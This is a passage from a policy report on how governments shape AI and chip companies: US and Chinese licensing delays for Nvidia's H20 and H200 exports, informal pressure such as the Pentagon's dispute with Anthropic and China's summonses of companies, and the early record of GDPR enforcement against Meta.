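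The CAC's November announcement lists one human-like interactive service among the 133 new filings for September and October, and the figures for July and August do not list any. Dozens of companion apps may be waiting for approval, or their owners may believe that an older filing already covers them or that the emotional interaction they offer is not "sustained". Readers cannot tell from the list which of these explanations apply, because a company appears on it only after the CAC approves its filing.

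## What can a licensing queue do to a policy? AI chips for China

A company that wants to offer a chatbot in China waits until officials accept its filing. American companies that want to sell advanced AI chips to China wait similarly, except that US law openly calls the permission a licence. In July 2025 and again that December, the US government indicated that it would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell a chip to Chinese companies, a different one each time. Weeks after the first announcement, Nvidia still had no licences. The second chip took about eight months to reach China in any quantity, and by then officials in Beijing were also holding it back.

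### Who decides on an export licence

The seller applies for the licence. Before a sale to Alibaba, for example, Nvidia has to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the chip model, the quantity, the buyer, and the other firms that will handle the chips on the way, such as the one that builds them into servers. BIS can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions.

The Commerce Department rarely decides on export applications alone. Under an executive order from 1995, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review them too. Each has 30 days to object, and a department that does not reply is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through committees of senior officials and can reach the president. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, but time spent on some steps, such as checking a buyer abroad, does not count towards the limit.

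Export rules also set the starting point for officials reviewing a license application. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse unless the seller gives them a good reason to approve. Under *case-by-case review*, they weigh each application on its merits, with no default answer. Suppose the buyer is a cloud company that also rents servers to a university with military ties. Under a presumption of denial, officials would probably reject the application because of that customer. Under case-by-case review, they could approve half the chips and forbid the buyer to use them for the university.

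A licensing policy's starting point affects the decision more than it affects how long the decision takes. Until the decision comes, a seller under the friendlier policy is no better off than one under the strict policy.

### The H20: allowed, but not licensed

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the US government restricted the company's better ones. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well, and sales stopped. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in one quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next.

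Wccftech reported that Nvidia applied in July to resume sales of the H20 and said US officials had assured it of prompt licences. John Moolenar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, promised to ask the Commerce Department for an explanation because he believed the H20 had helped Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek to rise.

Weeks later, hundreds of thousands of chips were still waiting for licences. Officials called it the worst backlog of applications in more than thirty years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*, which relays a Reuters investigation. BIS took 38 days on average to answer an application in 2023, but in 2025 companies could not get an estimate of how long an answer would take. Sean Stein, head of a council of American companies that trade with China, said whole sectors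 had no sign of "if or when licenses will be issued".

The report gives several causes. Experienced officials had left under the Trump administration's drive to shrink the government, and important posts were vacant, including some in the export control offices in China. Staff also blamed Jeffrey Kessler, who had taken over BIS in March. Kessler had reportedly urged them to limit direct contact with companies, told them to enter every meeting in a central spreadsheet, and was hard to meet. Officials who cannot easily phone an exporter will take longer to clear up small questions about an order.

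The evidence mostly suggests that overload, rather than a hidden policy towards China, caused the delay. The same backlog held up radar and sonar exports to Latin America, which had nothing to do with China policy. The administration had also allowed H20 sales partly to help its trade talks with Beijing, so the delay worked against its own bargaining. As with China's chatbot filings, overload made the rule stricter, because exporters cannot ship until they get an answer.

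BIS began to issue H20 licences that August. By then Chinese officials were urging companies not to buy the chip.

### The H200: a year in dates

The H200, released in 2023, is a much stronger chip, though it is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States still does not allow China to buy. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers in China" if the US government received 25 percent of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). On December 19, before a rule was issued, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

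On January 13, 2026, the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, but only for sellers that meet certain requirements. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the seller must show that the exports will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures and screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

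Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported that China also could not import more than half the number of chips sold in the United States, and that the military could not use them. The testing requirement gave the government a way to collect its 25 percent. A Taiwanese company makes the H200, so the chips had to enter the United States for testing before going on to China, and the government charged a tariff when they entered.

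The rule worried lawmakers from the start, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported that week. But for months few, if any, sales followed. On February 24, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

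By May 11, BIS had approved 21 applications, and its records marked the licences "Approved, not shipped". Three days later, Reuters reported, via The Next Web, that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy chips but that none had received any. They included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and distributors such as Lenovo, and each could buy up to 75,000 chips.

On July 14, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong and called the quantity "trivial," according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the number of licensed buyers was still growing.

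The first sizeable deliveries came in August. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, out of the 100,000 the United States now allowed each of them (Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026)).

On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter to October 25, but had stopped shipping them and expected no such sales in the next quarter. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, had resigned as chief executive the week before.

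### Permission from Beijing

A US licence lets Nvidia sell, but a Chinese company also needs its own government's permission to import. Early in 2026 Beijing told technology companies to pause their H200 orders, according to The Next Web, while the State Council, China's cabinet, pushed a supply-chain review to reduce dependence on American chips.

The limits then became more precise, though the government does not seem to have published them, and most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of chips for training AI models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and the companies were to favour Chinese processors for running trained models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*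 (2026), a Reuters story, reports this. The two Chinese ministries Reuters approached did not comment.

In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland and had told them they could ship it to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. Sending the chips there does not help the buyers much because, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the city cannot power them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the Chinese approvals as case-by-case too, so by August each order needed separate approval from two governments.

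These instructions are one example of how governments apply pressure without a rule. They also make it hard to say how much of the delay each country caused. Until the spring of 2026, the US licensing queue would have delayed the H200 even if Beijing had wanted every chip. After May, about ten companies had licences but still received almost nothing, so the queue cannot explain their wait. Beijing's limits probably explain most of it, though Nvidia also had to test the chips and move them through the United States.

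### Chips approved, sold, stored and delivered

On November 19 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the licence records public. Congress rarely does this, because export applications are normally confidential. The records, Nvidia's results and the Reuters reports now give at least five figures for chips going to China, and these figures measure different things.

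| Stage | Number of chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3,444,160 | H200 and MI325X, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved | 879,868 | The same two chips, up to May 11 |
| Sold | Roughly 80,000 | Estimate from Nvidia's $2.4 billion, quarter to October 25 |
| Stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | H200 only, early November, from two anonymous sources |
| Delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 each to several companies | H200 only, by early November, from one anonymous source |

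The estimate of chips sold assumes a price of $30,000 each, which is a reasonable guess. AsiaOne reports that in late October 2026 Chinese dealers were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out to about $37,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the server.

The sales and delivery figures are then fairly consistent. If "several" companies means three to six, they received 30,000 to 60,000 chips, and the rest of the 80,000 could be in Hong Kong. Some chips also reached the mainland through intermediaries, but nobody has said how many.

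The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are harder to explain. At $30,000 each they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported, so most of the stockpile cannot be in that quarter's sales. It cannot be in earlier quarters' sales either, since Kessler had called shipments to Hong Kong trivial in mid-July. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the chips, and Nvidia would have recorded the sales only when the buyers took them over. Or the two sources may have been wrong about the size of the stockpile.

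The total number of approved chips includes AMD's. Mark (2026), in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, puts the H200s at 579,868. This is a blog post and weak evidence, but subtracting its figure from the total leaves exactly 300,000 chips for AMD, which is at least plausible. If that figure is right, the Hong Kong stockpile alone is larger than everything BIS had approved for Nvidia by May 11, so BIS must have granted more licences later. That would fit Li's report in July and the rise in the limit per company from 75,000 to 100,000.

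On these figures, the chips known to have reached the mainland are between 3 and 7 percent of the number approved by May. Whether the United States "let China have" the H200 depends on which row of the table one uses.

### Were the approvals rushed?

Some officials and reporters complain instead that BIS approved chips too quickly. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

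The New York Times had reported earlier that month that two of the Chinese firms involved, Maginfra and New Matrix, had empty offices and connections to companies under US sanctions. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers despite the firm's ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted company. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips have empty* summarises the same investigation. Neither firm answered CNBC's questions.

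The committee's records show both firms in several of Nvidia's applications, and Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, called them suspected "smuggling fronts". The committee also said that every application gave a "low" rating to the risk of diversion, meaning that the chips might end up with someone else. A rating that is the same for every application, even one naming a firm with an empty office, is of little use to an official judging that risk.

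Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists approved sales of 150,000 chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. Together the four companies account for about 31 percent of the approved chips, and all of them are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this "calls into question" whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. His point is weaker for some of the buyers, because the Pentagon added them to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

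The Commerce Department replied that its approach rests on the January rule, with its "significant additional national security-related requirements". BIS said that several agencies consult on its decisions, and that Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals. Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year and that its limited shipments were legal. None of these replies addresses the claim about Kessler, because an official can consult the Defense Department and then overrule it. Under the executive order, the committees are supposed to settle such disagreements.

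Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the approvals were not careless, because BIS seemed to have approved about a quarter of the chips requested. That share is right, but it does not show that BIS rejected the rest, since some applications may still have been pending in May. Companies also have reason to request far more chips than they expect to get, as Nvidia may have done when it requested 445,000 for Tencent. Careful review would have considered who was buying, and a low overall share is little evidence that BIS did so.

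The complaints about slowness and haste are compatible. Staff described the backlog in the summer of 2025, while the claims about pressure concern the autumn of 2026 or a little earlier. Slowness and haste can also occur together. If an office has too few people, its head decides which files staff take up first and how long they spend on each, and a file that jumps the queue may get less scrutiny than it would have in its turn. In that case, the H200 rule would have been stricter in practice than on paper for most of 2026, since far fewer chips moved than the text allowed, but looser in the vetting of buyers.

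### How delay differs from refusal

When BIS plans to refuse a licence, it has to give the seller its reasons, and the seller can respond and later appeal. A seller whose application is still pending has no decision to challenge. Its lawyers can ask for news, but they may not get any if staff have been told to limit contact with companies.

Refusing also forces a government to take a position in public. By delaying, Washington could tell Nvidia and Beijing that it allowed the sales while few chips shipped. Beijing gained more from delay, because it never had to announce a ban that would have annoyed its own technology companies. It could let in 10,000 chips at a time for training while keeping most of the market for Chinese chipmakers. With a published ban, officials would have had to amend the text for every exception.

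Delay is also easier to bargain with than refusal, because a government that has only been slow can make a deal by speeding up, without having to reverse itself in public. In May, Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing, hoping China would accept the H200s that Washington had already cleared, and The Next Web expected the Chinese side to ask for looser American limits on chipmaking equipment.

Licensing delays mostly hurt companies that plan on approval. Nvidia restarted H200 production in the spring to fill Chinese orders, and had reportedly demanded full payment in advance to guard against cancellations. If either government had clearly refused in January, Nvidia would have had little reason to make those chips for China and could have used the factory capacity for other customers. The H200 also loses value as newer chips come out, so a licence that arrives eight months late is worth less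 to the buyer, at least if the buyer has alternatives.

Buyers turn to substitutes while licences are pending. Stein warned in 2025 that Chinese companies were already making deals with other suppliers. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that meets the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Others rented computing power from data centres in third countries, until BIS issued a rule against this on November 16. Refusing the licences might have pushed buyers towards the same substitutes sooner.

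BIS's leaders can use delay because they control the queue. The State, Defense and Energy Departments have less scope to do so, since their silence counts as consent after 30 days and they have to object openly to slow a licence down. Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) describes Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would give two congressional committees 30 days to review a licence and possibly block it. The White House and the Treasury can also step in, so BIS does not always set the policy. BIS said that the November rule on rented computing power was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

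Beijing has the most freedom to delay, because it has no publicly known deadline for approving imports. Nvidia can also hold back chips, as it did in November. It has not said whether it did so because of Beijing's limits, the scrutiny in Washington or something else. From outside, a halt by the seller looks the same as a delay by either government.

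## How do governments change company behaviour without a rule?

Many governments steer companies with unwritten requests, as Beijing reportedly did over Nvidia's H200 chip. An official asks for something that no rule requires, and the company agrees because the same government buys from it, licenses it, investigates it or sets tariffs on its goods. Some governments do this even though their own courts forbid some forms of it.

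Governments can put informal pressure on companies, which Americans call jawboning. Suppose an official phones a cloud company and asks it to stop hosting a particular chatbot. Dropping that customer would cost the company $2 million, but it also has a $200 million contract with the official's government, up for renewal in the spring. If its managers think refusing would raise the chance of losing the contract by 2 percentage points, the expected cost of refusing is $4 million, so they drop the chatbot. The official doesn't need to mention the contract, and may not have thought of it.

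Informal pressure leaves few written records. The official has no text to publish and may prefer the phone to email. The company would rather not tell its customers that it gave way, and it can present the change as its own decision. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from leaks, lawsuits and people who later speak publicly. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to a House committee that Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company in 2021 to remove posts about Covid-19. He wrote three years after the events, to a Republican-led committee that was keen to hear the claim, and he added that the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own.

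### Where American law draws the line

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, limits some of this pressure. The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that wrote to book distributors listing titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone. But in its letters it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually called soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor pulled the books from shops. The publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the commission was running a system of informal censorship through "thinly veiled threats".

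The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group, sold to its members. The NRA alleged that she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that the state would be less interested in their other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, was illegal coercion. Officials may criticise a group as harshly as they like and urge others to shun it, but they may not use their power over a third party to punish the group's speech.

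Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by looking at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. "We think you should drop this customer" is persuasion from a senator's press officer, but it is much closer to a threat from the person who decides next month whether to renew the company's licence.

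*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) is the reason few people win such cases. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Although the record ran to more than 26,000 pages, the Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that lets a person sue. The platforms had begun removing such posts before much of the pressure, and had their own reasons to do so. The plaintiffs could not link particular removals to particular officials, or show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

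The company under pressure could prove coercion more easily than the person whose speech it removed, but it rarely sues because it still needs its licence. That usually leaves the lawsuit to the person, who was not present when officials pressed the company. Even a plaintiff who proves coercion may get no money, because officials are immune from damages unless earlier cases had clearly settled that their conduct was illegal. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the NRA's claim against Vullo on that ground.

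The First Amendment also covers only pressure aimed at speech, so an official who presses a chipmaker to hold back a shipment may not violate it. To challenge the official in court, the chipmaker would have to find a statute that the official had exceeded and persuade the court that a phone call counts as a government decision.

### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

In 2026 one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused and sued the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The lawsuit has left an unusually full record. The best account of the facts is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a 59-page ruling issued in August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which draws on both sides' emails.

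US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

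At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth went beyond bargaining over terms. He told Amodei that if Anthropic did not accept the Department's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27, the Department would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the military's other suppliers. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

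Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Neither post was a regulation, but agencies acted on Trump's within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, a State Department message ordered everything cancelled "ASAP", and the Treasury and several other departments followed over the next few days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the military.

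The formal decision came only on March 3. It was based on a four-page memo, dated the day before, by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In court, government lawyers described a much narrower restriction than the one in Hegseth's post. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they conceded that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work, and could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a military system, unless the Department separately told them to stop. A contractor who had read only the post would have cancelled its subscription, which the legal decision did not require.

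### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the Department had relied on two statutes. A 2010 statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. A 2018 statute covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under it.

| Measure | What it did | Ruling |
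|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Illegal (California, August 27) |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Told military suppliers to end all business with Anthropic | Illegal (California, August 27) |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems | Illegal (California, August 27) |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Let the Department bar Anthropic from its contracts and subcontracts | Legal, by 2–1 (D.C. Circuit, September 25) |

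The statutes' wording explains part of the difference, but the courts also disagreed about why the Department had acted. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the Department excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and that the First Amendment does not protect such a refusal. The majority relied on the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI for years, and Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, but the Department kept negotiating and acted only when the talks failed.

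The California judge interpreted the events of the same months as retaliation. Anthropic's restrictions had stood for two years while the Department praised Claude and gave the company a top-secret clearance. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers were covering the dispute, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. The Department had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, regardless of contractual rights. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk, so the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation.

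Timing alone cannot show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal or to his public criticism, since his statement of February 26 was both. The D.C. Circuit's account explains well why the Department stopped buying Claude, which even the California judge agreed it was free to do. It explains less well why a housing agency also stopped, but the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under the 2018 law.

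The courts also differed on whether Anthropic could sabotage anything. The California court stressed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has it. The D.C. Circuit stressed that the company trains restrictions into its models beforehand, and that these have more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the known example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Both points can be true, because a company with no access to a delivered model still decides how to train the next one.

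Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law did not authorise the designation. At the hearing in May, she had called it a "spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words suggested the law was aimed at different threats.

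For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split panel and a conflicting ruling in California do make this case a natural candidate for rehearing.

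The administration has not been consistent. In the spring, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. In September, after the California ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

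Other developers can learn from the episode without the government contacting them. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Department after the dispute, as JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation* notes. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. It is unknown whether any company has since dropped a restriction it would otherwise have kept. A company that did so would have no reason to sue, so no court record would show it.

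### Promises to the White House

Voluntary commitments fall between a private request and a rule. The company publishes its promise, so outsiders can check it, but no legislature has voted on it.

On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general) with President Trump. The accord set no dates for its main tasks, and the president's AI task force supplied them later. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The EU made a similar sequencing mistake, but companies there faced legal duties,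 which the accord's signatories do not.

No statute penalises a company that misses the December date. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, which might cover a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor. It could do little about one that admitted being late. The pressure on signatories comes mostly from their other dealings with the federal government. Nvidia needs export licences, SpaceX launches satellites for the military, and Anthropic would presumably like its Pentagon work back. That pressure is strong while the White House cares about the accord, but it could quickly disappear if the president lost interest.

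In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden White House, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect the models' weights, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in 2024. The promises were to last until regulation covered roughly the same ground, but Congress never passed such a law. President Biden ordered developers to report some safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

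The companies kept some of the promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on their public disclosures. The average was a little over half of the available points, and the highest scorer, OpenAI, got 83 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. That result probably overstates the failure, since a company with good security has reason not to describe it. But a promise that outsiders cannot check puts little pressure on the company that made it. Outside auditors could improve this if they are free to publish their findings.

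The 2023 commitments may have mattered most as an early version of later policy. External testing later appeared in the EU's code of practice, and California's SB 53 made publishing safety frameworks a legal duty.

### A summons for talks

Chinese regulators have turned informal talks with companies into a recognised procedure called *yuetan*, usually translated as summoning a company for talks. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, lets officials summon a company's legal representative or responsible manager when they find a significant security risk, and the internet regulator, the CAC, issued rules on summoning news sites in 2015. Although the summons has a legal basis, officials often make requests at these meetings that have no legal basis, or none that they publish.

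The authority often announces the summons, which is the main difference from American jawboning. Investors, advertisers and other regulators read the notice, so the company has to be seen to respond. The company has little realistic chance of challenging the summons in court.

On December 29, 2017, the CAC's Beijing office announced that it had summoned the managers of Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, which chooses stories for each reader by algorithm, over vulgar content and carrying news without the proper permission. That evening Toutiao stopped updating six of its channels for 24 hours, including the main recommendation feed. Within days it had closed its "society" channel, suspended or banned more than a thousand accounts, and advertised for 2,000 more content reviewers. It had also given a prominent place to a channel called "New Era", a slogan of Xi Jinping's. No published rule required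 a news app to hire a set number of reviewers or promote a political slogan.

The concessions did not protect ByteDance for long. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered it to permanently close its joke app, Neihan Duanzi. The founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to increase the number of reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The talks were the lower level of an enforcement pyramid, with a real sanction above them, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Their model also assumes that the company knows which rule it must obey.

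The CAC also summons foreign companies. On July 31, 2025, two weeks after the US government said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China again, the CAC announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors" that would let someone track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. The CAC published no finding and banned nothing, but the notice gave Chinese buyers a new reason to hesitate.

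### American pressure on Brussels

A government can also pressure another government's regulator. The US administration has openly threatened the European Commission, so these threats are unusually well documented, though their effect is uncertain.

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. That April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice for AI models. In August Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips against countries whose digital rules hit American technology companies. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that the United States could offer a deal on steel and aluminium if they changed their approach to digital rules. In December the State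 Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States.

The clearest sign of an effect is a delay. According to Reuters, the European Commission was about to announce a competition decision against Google at the start of September 2025 but held it back after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. Trade officials do not normally have a say in competition cases. The Commission still announced a fine that same week, so the pressure seems to have delayed the decision by only a few days.

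The AI Omnibus is the more important case, but its cause is harder to establish. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules after months of American complaints and five days before Lutnick's offer. In July, its spokesman had ruled out any pause, while the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had called for a two-year delay. The standards were also late. American pressure may have changed the Commission's position, but the Commission also had its own reasons for a delay, as the platforms did in *Murthy*, and the dates alone cannot show which mattered.

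The changes in the Omnibus mostly suggest that it was not a response to American pressure. The rules for general-purpose models weigh most on American companies, because most of the leading developers are American. The Commission kept those rules on schedule and published the code that Washington had opposed, and the Omnibus widened the AI Office's powers over the same developers. If the Commission had been trading delays for lower tariffs, it would probably have delayed these rules.

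Pressure from Washington could still have effects that outsiders cannot see. Officials can open a case a year later than they would have, set a fine nearer the bottom of the range, or set a complaint aside, and each would look like ordinary discretion. The Commission's published decisions can rule out a general surrender to Washington, but they provide very little evidence about the investigations it never opened.

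## What does the record of earlier platform rules show?

New York has enforced its hiring law for more than three years with little visible result, and the EU's AI Office has had its full powers only since August 2026. Neither record is long enough to show whether weak early enforcement lasts. Older laws on personal data and online platforms have longer records. In Europe, they typically produced no large fines for two or three years and then a series of them, although companies have paid almost none of the money due under the oldest law. China hardly applied its competition law to platforms for twelve years, then fined the largest one less than four months after opening a case.

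### Complaints that waited in Ireland

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018, requires a company to have a legal basis, such as the user's consent, before it uses personal data. National data protection authorities enforce it. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with its *lead authority*, the one in the country where it has its main European office. For Meta, TikTok and many other large technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

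The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities can object to it. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit, settles the dispute.

On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed four complaints, arguing that large online services had forced people to consent to the use of their data. The French data protection authority handled the complaint about Google because it found that Google's Irish office had no real say over the data, which left Google without a lead authority. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the complaint. The complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went to Ireland, which took more than four and a half years to decide them.

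*From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) describes how Meta rewrote its terms of service shortly before the GDPR took effect. Meta argued that it did not have to ask for consent to personalised advertising, because users who accepted the terms had made a contract with it and it needed the advertising to perform that contract. The Irish authority accepted this in its draft decision. Other authorities objected that the argument "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument". The European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish authority, which then fined Meta €390 million. If the other authorities had not had the right to object, the more lenient reading would presumably have become final.

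### Fines imposed and fines paid

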